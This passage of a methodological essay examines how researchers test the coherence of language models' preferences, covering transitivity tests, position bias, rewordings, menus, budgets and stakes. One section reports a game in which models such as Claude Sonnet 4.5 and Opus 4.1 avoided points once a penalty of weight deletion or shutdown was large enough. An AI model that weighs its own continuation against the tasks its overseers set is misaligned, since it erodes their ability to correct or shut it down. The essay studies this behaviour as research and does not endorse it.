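The scale varies almost fortyfold, yet the three least sharp models have the highest transitivity scores. By these estimates, if two portfolios differ by five points of utility, Llama 3.1 8B picks the better one with probability 0.55 and Gemma 4 31B with probability 0.999. A cycle rate based on single answers would probably have made Gemma look far more coherent than Llama. The table shows that a model can have very low sharpness and still have an almost perfectly consistent order. It doesn't show that sharper models are less coherent, because the differences in transitivity are small and portfolios described by two numbers are easy to rank.

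### A mixture of orders can pass or fail with temperature

The mixture model of transitive preference behaves differently. If every answer follows some consistent order, though not always the same one, the choice probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

The inequality holds because its left side is a weighted average of each order's contribution, and no order contributes more than 1. An order that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so it contributes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Every other order contributes 1 or 0.

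The table gives the left side of the inequality for two choosers. One has a preference cycle in which each majority choice has probability 0.6 at temperature 1. The other is the professor from Regenwetter and colleagues, whose choices have probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 and form an order.

| Temperature | Cycle at 0.6 | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
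| 0.1 | 1.95 | 1.0002 |

The cyclic chooser passes the mixture condition at a temperature of 1 and fails it below about 0.58, the temperature at which each majority choice reaches a probability of two thirds. The professor passes at 2 and fails at 1, although his order of preference never changes. At a high enough temperature every chooser passes, because all the probabilities approach one half. The condition is therefore unsuitable for comparing a base model with its sharper post-trained version, as Song and colleagues did with Llama.

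A chooser who satisfies moderate transitivity always satisfies the triangle inequality. With up to five options, the triangle inequality is enough to guarantee that some mixture of orders produces the choices, but with six or more, further conditions apply. *Is Complexity the Problem?* gives an example with a list of seven options, where choices between options one or two places apart are close to even and choices between options at least three places apart are nearly certain. These choices satisfy even strong transitivity, yet no mixture of orders can produce them. Failing the mixture test is therefore weak evidence of incoherence, especially with many options.

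### Five models judge moral violations

Wasson and colleagues applied three such tests to GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. They used seven moral principles from a psychological theory called Moral Foundations Theory: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each question described violations of two principles and asked which was morally worse. For example, a boy setting traps to kill stray cats violated physical care, and the US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans violated loyalty.

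Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers took the situations from a published collection and used people's ratings to group them into six levels of severity. They presented the 21 pairs at each level in both orders, which gave 12 sets per model. They turned reasoning off and read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" from the first token, so there was no sampling error.

For each set, they tested whether the majority choices formed an order, whether the model followed one order with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, and whether a mixture of orders could produce the probabilities. The table shows how many sets passed.

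| Model | Majority choices form an order | At least 0.9 on every pair | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (out of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Only the first column is independent of temperature. At a low enough temperature, all 36 ordered sets would also pass the 0.9 test, barring exact ties. At a high enough temperature, none would pass it, but all 60 would pass the mixture test, including the 24 sets whose majority choices contain cycles.

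DeepSeek's choices were consistently ordered but not all firm. A single hesitant answer among the 21 is enough to fail the 0.9 test, so it may still have been firm on most pairs. By the 0.9 test alone, it would look no more coherent than Gemini. Llama 4 passed the 0.9 test once but never the mixture test, so even firm and perfectly ordered choices can fail to fit a mixture. For example, probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.92 make the left side of the triangle inequality 1.06, which is above the limit of 1.

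Thirty-six out of 60 is far above chance, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 choices form an order. But some of the 36 orders are due more to the position of the options than to morality.

### When reversing the options reverses the ranking

Wasson and colleagues compared the two presentation orders at each level of severity, giving 30 comparisons across the five models. In 26 of them, the ranking or the set of cycles changed. This count doesn't distinguish tiny changes from complete reversals, but the published rankings allow a finer comparison in 14 of the 30 cases. In those cases, the majority choices formed a ranking without cycles under both presentation orders, so one can count how many of the 21 pairs switched.

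| Model | Cases with an order both ways round | Pairs that switched in each case (out of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| Gemini | 2 | 17, 20 |
| Grok | 2 | 18, 20 |
| Llama 4 | 1 | 20 |

When the options' positions were swapped, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek kept nearly the same ranking, but Gemini, Grok and Llama 4 almost completely reversed theirs, so position decided nearly all of their choices. These reversed rankings still count as orders in the main results because the choices within each presentation had no cycles.

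A model could pass this way without comparing the situations. If researchers arrange the options in a fixed list and always show the earlier one first, a model that always answers "1" will reproduce the list as its ranking. The rankings of the three models here also varied with severity, so position alone does not explain them. Still, position bias can affect a test that temperature cannot. Averaging the log-odds over both presentation orders before testing would remove a constant bias. Wasson and colleagues have published the probabilities, so other researchers could do this.

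They instead averaged the probabilities over all 12 sets to show what pooling can hide. After pooling, every model except Llama 4 passed both the majority-choice and mixture tests. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, as did most people in an earlier study.

For DeepSeek, Grok and Gemini, the pooled ranking matched none of the 12 individual ones. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but their table shows its pooled ranking appearing in both presentations at the fourth level of severity. Gemini's pooled choices passed the mixture test even though none of its individual sets did. Position bias probably helped it pass, because averaging two firm and opposite answers gives a probability near one half, where the test is easy to pass. Sets that each pass the test always pass when pooled.

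The shared ranking may also be weak evidence about moral principles. Human raters had judged the violation of physical care worse than the violation of loyalty at every level of severity, so a model that responded only to severity would tend to put physical care above loyalty.

### Several orders or unequal noise?

Chawla and colleagues use strong transitivity to argue that a language model's inconsistencies come from several orders of preference rather than from noise around one. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 options each. Two tasks asked for judgments about which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. The other two had correct answers and asked which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. They gave each model all 1,225 pairs of options in each task, in four wordings and both presentation orders, and had it answer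 each version repeatedly.

They measured the strong-transitivity deficit. They ranked the options by average win rate, took every set of three in that order, and computed how far P(A, C), the probability of choosing A over C, fell short of the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C). If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both 0.9 and P(A, C) is 0.6, the deficit is 0.3. If P(A, C) is at least as large as the other two, the deficit is zero. They then averaged the deficit over all the sets of three.

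Sampling noise alone produces some deficit, so they estimated how much to expect from a chooser with a single scale of value. They fitted a curve that gives the probability of picking one option over another from the gap between the two options' average win rates. The curve could take any shape that never fell as the gap grew. They used it to simulate 1,000 data sets, each with as many answers as the real one. They rejected the single scale if nearly all the simulated deficits were smaller than the real one.

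The tests rejected transitivity for nearly every combination of model and task. Separate tests within each wording and presentation order were also significant throughout, so pooling over prompts can't be the whole explanation. The size of the effect, measured as the median excess over the simulated deficit, ranged from a negligible 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car.

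Temperature cannot create or remove a violation of strong transitivity, but it changes the size of the deficit. The deficit of 0.3 in the example would be 0.2 at a temperature of 2 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.1. Comparing deficits between a sharp model and an unsharp one would therefore reintroduce the confound. The comparison with simulated data is safer, because the simulations imitate each model's own level of noise. The imitation is only approximate, because in a sharp model the average win rates of the best options bunch together near one, so equal gaps in value no longer give equal gaps in win rate. Running the test on artificial choosers that have a single scale and are as sharp as the real models would show how often it gives a false positive.

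Having rejected a single scale, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, which they call components. For each answer, the mixture picks component k with probability π(k), and that component then picks A over B with probability

α(k)/2 + [1 − α(k)] / (1 + exp(−[θₖ(A) − θₖ(B)]))

where θₖ gives the values of the options in component k, and α(k) is the chance that the component ignores them and tosses a coin. The table shows the effective number of components, which is 1 if a single component has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. Stars mark fits that did not converge properly.

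| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Mixtures have more parameters than a single Bradley-Terry model, so they will fit the same data at least as well. To check for overfitting, the researchers predicted pairs left out of the fit. The mixture predicted these at least as well as a single component in most cases, with the largest gains on the runaway car and half-lives.

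On the factual tasks, the components mostly reflect confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the component with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and apply the idea of competing values only to the tasks that require judgments.

The evidence against simple noise is stronger than the evidence for several orders. In eight of the 28 combinations, three of them from Gemma 4 31B, the fit found a single component, yet the choices still violated strong transitivity by more than the simulations allowed. Something other than a mixture must explain those violations, and it could explain part of the others too. The highest component counts are also doubtful because they are close to the limit of five, and in tests on artificial data the method recovered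 five components less reliably than fewer.

Unequal noise could also explain violations of strong transitivity. Chawla and colleagues define random utility models as having the same independent noise for every option, and their test rejects only models of that kind. It does not reject Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstone model, which can violate strong transitivity because its variances differ. Moderate transitivity would be a fairer test of the Thurstone model, since independent normal noise can't violate that condition whatever the variances. Comparing the Thurstone model's held-out predictions with the mixture's would also help, because the mixture was compared only with single-scale Bradley-Terry models.

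Correlated noise is another possibility. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* notes that dependence between comparisons changes which transitivity conditions a model satisfies, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish correlated noise from several preference orders.

The letters used as labels could also have produced violations. The published procedure assigns two random letters to each pair of options and keeps them through every wording, presentation order and repetition. If a model is biased toward some letters, the bias shifts each pair's log-odds by its own fixed amount. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, which is perfectly additive. If the letters lower the last pair's log-odds by 1.5, to 0.5, its probability falls to 0.62, below the 0.73 of the other two, and strong transitivity fails. Repeating the questions with the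 same letters would not reveal the problem. Chawla and colleagues suggest a separate check for label effects, but the controls they report cover only wording and presentation order.

It is also unclear what a mixture would mean for a model that doesn't reason before answering. Given a prompt, such a model computes one set of probabilities and draws its answer from them, with no earlier random step in which it could settle on an order. Here the mixture is best understood as a description of the choice probabilities, and Chawla and colleagues say only that models behave "as if" they had several orders. In a reasoning model, the text written before the answer could select an order, and researchers could check whether answers from different components of the mixture come with different reasons.

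### How many answers the tests need

Sharpness can affect how many answers are needed to test a condition even when it doesn't affect whether the condition holds. Most tests of weak transitivity assume that it holds and look for evidence of a violation. If researchers find none, the preferences may be transitive, or the researchers may have collected too few answers to detect a violation.

*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the burden of proof by assuming that weak transitivity fails and rejecting that assumption only if the answers contradict it clearly enough. For every set of three options, the test measures how strongly the answers count against the closest pattern that would violate weak transitivity. The set with the weakest evidence determines the result. With enough answers per pair, the risk of wrongly declaring a model transitive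 stays at the chosen level, such as 5%, however many options there are.

If a model ranks three options A over B over C and gives the higher-ranked option 60% of the answers on every pair, the evidence reaches Toyoda's 5% threshold at about 105 answers per pair. At 90%, about six are enough, although the theory behind the threshold assumes larger samples. Long lists need more answers, because every set of three has to pass. In simulations with 100 to 900 answers per pair, the test generally detected transitivity more often with more answers and with probabilities further from one half. So a sharp model can pass the test with few answers, while a base model whose preferences are just as ordered may fail for lack of data.

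Toyoda leaves a test that could verify strong transitivity to future work. Sampled answers are poorly suited to such a test when a model's choice probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, because strong transitivity depends on how those probabilities rank against each other. For example, strong transitivity fails if A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.999, but A beats C with probability 0.99. With 20 answers per pair, though, all 60 answers would probably follow the order, and the observed shares of 1, 1 and 1 would satisfy strong transitivity. Researchers would need roughly 1,000 answers per pair to tell 0.99 from 0.999 reliably. With token probabilities, they could read the difference directly, as log-odds of 4.6 and 6.9.

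Lowering the temperature can therefore make violations of strong transitivity disappear from sampled data, but it cannot remove them from the model. To test a very sharp model for strong or moderate transitivity, researchers need its token probabilities, which are no longer available for several leading models.

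## Coherence tests that still work when every answer is certain

Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and its developer hides the token probabilities. Repeating a prompt then gives researchers no new information. The noise ceiling is 100%, weak stochastic transitivity becomes ordinary transitivity, and researchers can't match the model's temperature to another's. They can still look for preference cycles, and any cycle they find is real, at least for those exact prompts. To learn more, they have to change the question in a way that should affect a coherent chooser's answer predictably or not at all.

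### The same question in other words

Rewording a question should not change a coherent model's answer. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, had eight models choose between pairs of values, such as security and self-direction, at temperature 0. Lee combined each of the 45 pairs that ten values make with seven professional fields, three levels of severity and three deadlines, and ran every combination in five story variants. Including similar questions about types of evidence and sources of information, the study collected 366,120 answers.

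Lee reports two measures of stability for the choices between values:

- **Test-retest reliability** is the share of repeated prompts that got the same answer both times. It ranged from 91.7% to 98.6% across the models.
- **The paired consistency score** is the share of combinations in which all five story variants got the same answer. It ranged from 57.4% to 69.2%.

A model that always chooses security in one story and self-direction in another would score perfectly on the first measure and badly on the second. Lee concludes that most of the instability comes from differences between the stories and little from random noise.

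The two scores are on different scales, because five answers have more chances to disagree than two. We can convert one into the other by counting the pairs of answers that agree. If five answers split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree, and if they split three to two, four do. By this count, two variants of the same dilemma agreed between 74% and 83% of the time in the least consistent model, and between 82% and 88% in the most consistent. Both ranges are below the lowest repeat agreement of 91.7%, so Lee's conclusion still holds, but the gap is much smaller than the gap between the published scores.

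There are other reasons for caution. Lee's prompts gave only the conditions of each dilemma and told the model to invent the story, so some stories may have contained details that made a different choice sensible. At least three of any five answers to a two-way question must agree, yet Lee takes such agreement among the five variants as a sign of genuine preferences. The retest supposedly came three to four weeks after the first test, but two of the eight models only entered the study on the last two days of data collection.

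Models were almost perfectly consistent when choosing between universalism (concern for all people and nature) and hedonism, and least consistent when choosing between universalism and security. Lee attributes this to how closely related the values are in psychological theory. But universalism and security are also the two values that most of the models rank highest, while hedonism is near the bottom. We would expect the same pattern if each new story added a random amount to the value of each option. Differences between stories would then have the same effect as sampling noise in a less predictable model.

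Birnbaum's method of estimating a person's error rate e by asking each question twice is part of what psychologists call the true-and-error model. The model assumes that a person has a true preference between the two options in each pair, which may change between sessions but not within one.

If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, researchers can instead ask each question in two wordings that should be equivalent. The error probability e is then the chance that a randomly chosen wording flips the answer. If two wordings give different answers for 18% of pairs, e is 0.1, as it would be with repeated questions. Researchers can then ask about each pair from A, B and C in one set of wordings, and again in another.

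| | True preferences form an order | True preferences form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle in the first set of wordings | 9% | 73% |
| Same cycle in both sets | 0.7% | 53% |

The first row matches the earlier figures for a model that makes each majority choice 90% of the time. An accidental cycle rarely reappears when the questions are reworded. A single cycle is about eight times as likely from a model with a real cycle as from one whose preferences are ordered, while a cycle that reappears in new wordings is about 80 times as likely.

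The calculation assumes that each wording flips answers independently. If every wording lists the kayak before the horse, a position bias will look like a true preference for kayaks. Researchers should randomize the wording and the order of the options separately for each question. If wording flipped every pair equally often, the disagreement in Lee's study would create accidental cycles in roughly 6% to 13% of triples, even in a model with a perfectly consistent ranking, so a cycle rate in that range would not be evidence of incoherent values.

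### Outcomes whose order is known

Hardly anyone would dispute that saving 60 giant pandas is better than saving one. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses orderings like this to check the utilities it fitted to seven models' choices at temperature 0. For each religion, animal species and nationality, it computed the rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility. The average was 0.9998, and the lowest average for any model in any of the three domains was 0.9979.

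A model with firm but arbitrary preferences would have scored near zero, so the check rules out the worst kind of incoherence. But it is easy to pass, because the outcomes for one species differ only in a number. Each fitted utility also averages over comparisons with many other outcomes, which can hide individual choices that contradict the expected order.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) look for those choices. They took 100 outcomes from the list in *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each, making a seven-tier "ladder" for every outcome. A web presentation of the same name by MINT, the lab behind the study, shows one ladder that runs from a person feeling "a faint flicker of contentment" for ten minutes to the most intense happiness of that person's life. The original outcome, "A human is happy for ten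 minutes", is in the middle.

The researchers compared every tier with 30 fixed alternatives, asking about each pair 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each order. A model should choose a better tier over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one. GLM-4.5 Hybrid failed this test when the alternative was saving an alligator's life. The share of its answers favoring human happiness fell between the third and fourth tiers and again between the sixth and seventh. If a model prefers the fourth tier to the third, the third to the alligator and the alligator to the fourth, its preferences form a cycle.

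When models compared two tiers of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when they compared each of the seven tiers with a fixed alternative, only 59.5% of the resulting preference curves never fell as the tiers improved. Ajayi and colleagues note that the models were mostly certain of each answer, so their choices were firm but not always consistent with each other. A model that answered arbitrarily but always repeated itself would produce a curve that never falls only about 6% of the time, because only 8 of the 128 possible sequences of seven yes-or-no choices never go from yes to no.

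Some of the falls may come from the wording. In the published happiness ladder, the middle tier is a short, plain sentence, while all the others describe how intense the feeling is. The first of GLM's two falls happened at that middle tier.

A larger problem is that a flat curve passes because it never falls. A model that prefers the alligator to every tier of happiness gives 0% seven times. It may care more about alligators, or it may be ignoring the tiers. The researchers also report how many curves had a statistically significant trend, and the two figures together set limits on how many curves both never fell and had a significant trend.

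| Model | Never falls | Clear trend | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% | 38.1–58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super, without reasoning | 71.9% | 89.6% | 61.5–71.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, with reasoning | 58.2% | 76.8% | 35.0–58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, without reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% | 11.4–25.3% |
| GLM-4.5 base model | 10.1% | 87.4% | 0–10.1% |

Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the study on the main measure, but at least 22% of its curves passed without a clear trend. If only curves that passed and had a clear trend count, Nemotron scores higher, whatever the exact overlap. The same check supports one of the study's main findings, that reasoning helps. With reasoning, the share of GPT-5.4 nano's curves that met both conditions rose from at most 25.3% to at least 35.0%, so flatter curves can't account for the whole improvement. For the larger GPT-5.4 models, they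 still could, based on the published figures.

The base model's very low score raises the problem of sharpness again, because the researchers scored the base model from its log-probabilities and the assistants from their answers. MINT takes the low score as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many personas and that post-training selects among them. But the scoring method alone can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model's probabilities of choosing the ladder outcome are 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.63, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. The model fails the test because of the small dip from 0.65 to 0.63. At temperature 0, the same model would choose the ladder outcome all seven times and pass. To compare the two kinds of model fairly, researchers could score the base model only on whether each probability is above or below one half.

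### Longer menus

Choices between pairs of options can't reveal every inconsistency. A chooser with one ranking picks the highest-ranked option from any menu, so adding an option should either leave the choice unchanged or make the chooser switch to the new option.

PrefGraph gives an example from GPT-4o mini at temperature 0. The model had to decide what to do with a job applicant who had five years of Python experience but no computer science degree. Offered "hold" or "phone screen", it chose "phone screen". When "auto-reject" was added as a third option, it chose "hold". Psychologists call this the compromise effect, because the new extreme option makes "hold" the middle one. A model that always did this could be certain of every answer, and its pairwise choices could rank the three actions without contradiction, but no single ranking would describe all its choices.

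Models seem to be much less coherent when they choose from larger menus than from pairs. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay tested four small open-weight models as film recommenders and measured how often they broke four rules.

| Rule | Violations |
|---|---|
| Transitivity: no cycles among pairs | 5–13% |
| Independence: adding options should not change the preference between two others | 30–59% |
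| Sen's alpha: an option chosen from a large menu should also be chosen from a smaller one that contains it | 37–65% |
| Sen's beta: if two options tie as best in a small menu, a larger menu should not make only one of them best | 4–6% |

Upadhyay describes the models as fairly consistent on pairs but not on sets. Sen's beta is an exception, since it is a rule about sets that the models rarely broke. This may be because it only applies when two options tie, which may not happen often.

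The rules also differ in how often they are broken by chance. Suppose a chooser picks at random from every menu and then sticks to those picks. Its pairwise choices form cycles in 25% of triples. If it chose A over B, adding C makes it switch to B a third of the time. If it chose A from all three, removing C makes it choose B over A half the time. A chooser with no preferences should therefore violate independence and alpha more often than transitivity. These chance rates change with larger menus. The recommenders' menu choices still look poor, because their violation rates of 30% to 65% are around what random picking would produce, whereas their cycle rates are well below chance.

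Adding an option can also change the positions or letters of the others. Unless researchers rotate the order of the options in both menus, they can't tell a change of preference from a position bias.

### Payments and budgets

A model can state amounts of money instead of picking options, and those amounts should be consistent with each other. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of a person's preferences and asked two types of question. In the first, they asked for the most that the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. In the second, they presented two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to find them equally good.

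Suppose the model estimates that a traveler would pay up to $200 for one room and $260 for another, and the rooms cost $150 and $180. The first offer leaves the traveler $50 better off and the second $80, so the second price could rise by $30 before the two offers were equally good. If the model is asked for that increase and answers $60 every time, its answer is perfectly certain but inconsistent with its own estimates.

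Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers. They then chose the dollar value for each item that best fit those averages, without assuming anything about which features matter. They did this for nine sets of questions per model. For five of the six models, no assignment of values fit any of the nine sets within sampling error. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no assignment fit four of the sets.

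The typical mismatch was 2% to 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Part of that difference comes from the design, which used only three room values to fit 23 average hotel answers for each traveler, compared with 19 values for 38 flight answers. More seriously, a model's answers to the two types of question sometimes favored opposite offers. Counting only cases where both preferences were statistically clear, this happened in one to six of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model.

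Qwen had the fewest significant contradictions but the largest mismatches for both flights and hotels. A likely explanation is that its answers varied more from one call to the next, which makes a contradiction harder to prove and also inflates the measured mismatch. Unusually, a sharper, more predictable model could therefore fail more significance tests even if its values were equally consistent. This problem disappears for a model that always gives the same figure, because any mismatch is real.

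These amounts are guesses about what someone else would pay, so they don't directly measure the model's own preferences. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person no matter how much they have already spent.

Budgets avoid that second assumption. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes giving a model some money to divide among goods, then changing the prices. Suppose the model has $12, apples cost $1, and loaves cost $2. It buys two apples and five loaves. Then the prices swap, and it buys five apples and two loaves. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only $9. The model has therefore chosen each bundle over the other when it could have bought the other and had money left.

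By Afriat's theorem, a set of such choices fits some sensible utility function exactly when it contains no contradiction of this kind, including contradictions that run through longer chains of choices. A common measure of a contradiction's severity, the critical cost efficiency index, is the largest share of each budget that one can count without producing the contradiction. Here it is 9/12, or 0.75, and a perfectly consistent chooser scores 1. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997. That study used only two goods and relatively few budgets, which leaves fewer opportunities for a contradiction. A model can also score 1 by always spending half its money on each good, however many budgets it faces.

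### Choices that never change with the stakes

A preference should also respond to how much is at stake. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck had eight models play a game where they chose one, two or three points. The goal was to get as many points as possible, but in five of the six versions choosing three brought a penalty, such as a temporary shutdown or a chance of having their weights deleted. In the sixth, choosing two brought free time. The researchers varied the size of each penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and asked 50 times at every level.

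A coherent chooser should take the three points while the penalty is small and, if it stops at some level, keep refusing at higher ones. When the penalty was deletion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the points up to level 4 and avoided them from level 5, while Claude Opus 4.1 stopped as soon as there was any chance of deletion. Both models switched once and completely, so a deterministic model can pass the test. It would fail if it accepted a penalty of 6 after refusing one of 5.

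Mikaelson and colleagues found what they call meaningful preference coherence in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario. Another 17 showed a weak trade-off and 26 showed none. But their results table shows that in 14 of those 26, the share of answers choosing the main option didn't change between levels. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, that share didn't change in any of the six scenarios.

A choice that never changes gives almost no information about coherence. Suppose a model always takes three points, even when the penalty is deletion. It may not mind deletion, or it may mind but care more about the third point. It may also be following the instruction to maximize points without considering the penalty. All three explanations fit the answers, which show only that the worst penalty offered wasn't enough to change the choice. To learn more, researchers would have to raise the penalty or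 lower the reward until the model switched. They could then change the number of points and check that the threshold for switching moved in the right direction.

The classification also depends on how sharply a model's choices change. A curve counts as coherent only if it never reverses direction, and with 50 answers per level, a model whose choices are noisy but orderly will often show a small reversal by chance. GPT-4o's willingness to accept restrictions on its capabilities varied by 90 percentage points across the levels, but its curve was classed as "unstable" and therefore as only a weak trade-off. A model that switches all at once avoids these chance reversals, but it can never reach the highest category, which requires a gradual change. The figure of 5 in 48 is therefore a poor estimate of how often models have coherent preferences.

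### When a different answer is reasonable

The main objection to most of these tests is that a sensible chooser pays attention to context. Two stories about security and freedom describe different situations, so the better choice may differ between them. A menu can also carry information. A diner who orders chicken in an unfamiliar restaurant may switch to steak after seeing that the kitchen also serves truffles, because the truffles suggest a good chef. PrefGraph found that GPT-4o mini sometimes refused every mild option in severe content moderation cases. PrefGraph's consistency test counted this as a violation, but it is better described as a fixed limit on what the model will do.

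Ford and colleagues point out that how a question is framed is also well known to affect how much people say they would pay. They tested no humans, so their results don't show whether language models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.

The objection is right about some kinds of variation, but researchers can design tests that account for it. Andrews recommends assigning the language model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role. In the true-and-error model, each role would be a separate session. The language model could then have different true preferences as a doctor and as a general, and only contradictions within a role would count against it.

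Context is also a poor explanation for incoherent answers in tests where the options have a known order. If a model prefers ten minutes of strong happiness to saving an alligator's life, it is hard to think of a reason for it to choose the alligator over ten minutes of more intense happiness. The two questions are otherwise identical, and the model prefers the more intense happiness when it compares the two levels directly.

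In the remaining cases, an explanation based on context should also predict the model's other choices. If a model chose security because one story involved a child, adding a child to other stories should push its choices the same way. Without that requirement, a kayak in one wording could count as a different option from a kayak in another, and no set of choices could form a cycle. A model is responding to context if its answers change with relevant details in a regular way, but its preference is unstable if they change with punctuation or with details that have no such effect elsewhere, even when each answer is certain.

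### A reporting checklist

A study that claims coherent preferences for a very predictable model should report:

- **Repeats and rewordings:** how often two answers agree when the prompt is identical and when only the wording changes, for the same questions, and who wrote the variants.
- **Cycles:** how many reappear in new wordings, and how many would arise by accident at the measured rate of disagreement.
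- **Known orders:** how many curves rise, how many fall somewhere and how many are flat.
- **Menus:** results for three or more options in rotated positions, with the violation rate that random picking would produce.
- **Amounts:** the size of each mismatch in money and how much repeated answers vary, as well as the number of significant contradictions.
- **Stakes:** the range tested, and how many choices never changed within it.
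- **Context:** the role the model had, and which differences between prompts the researchers decided in advance should matter.
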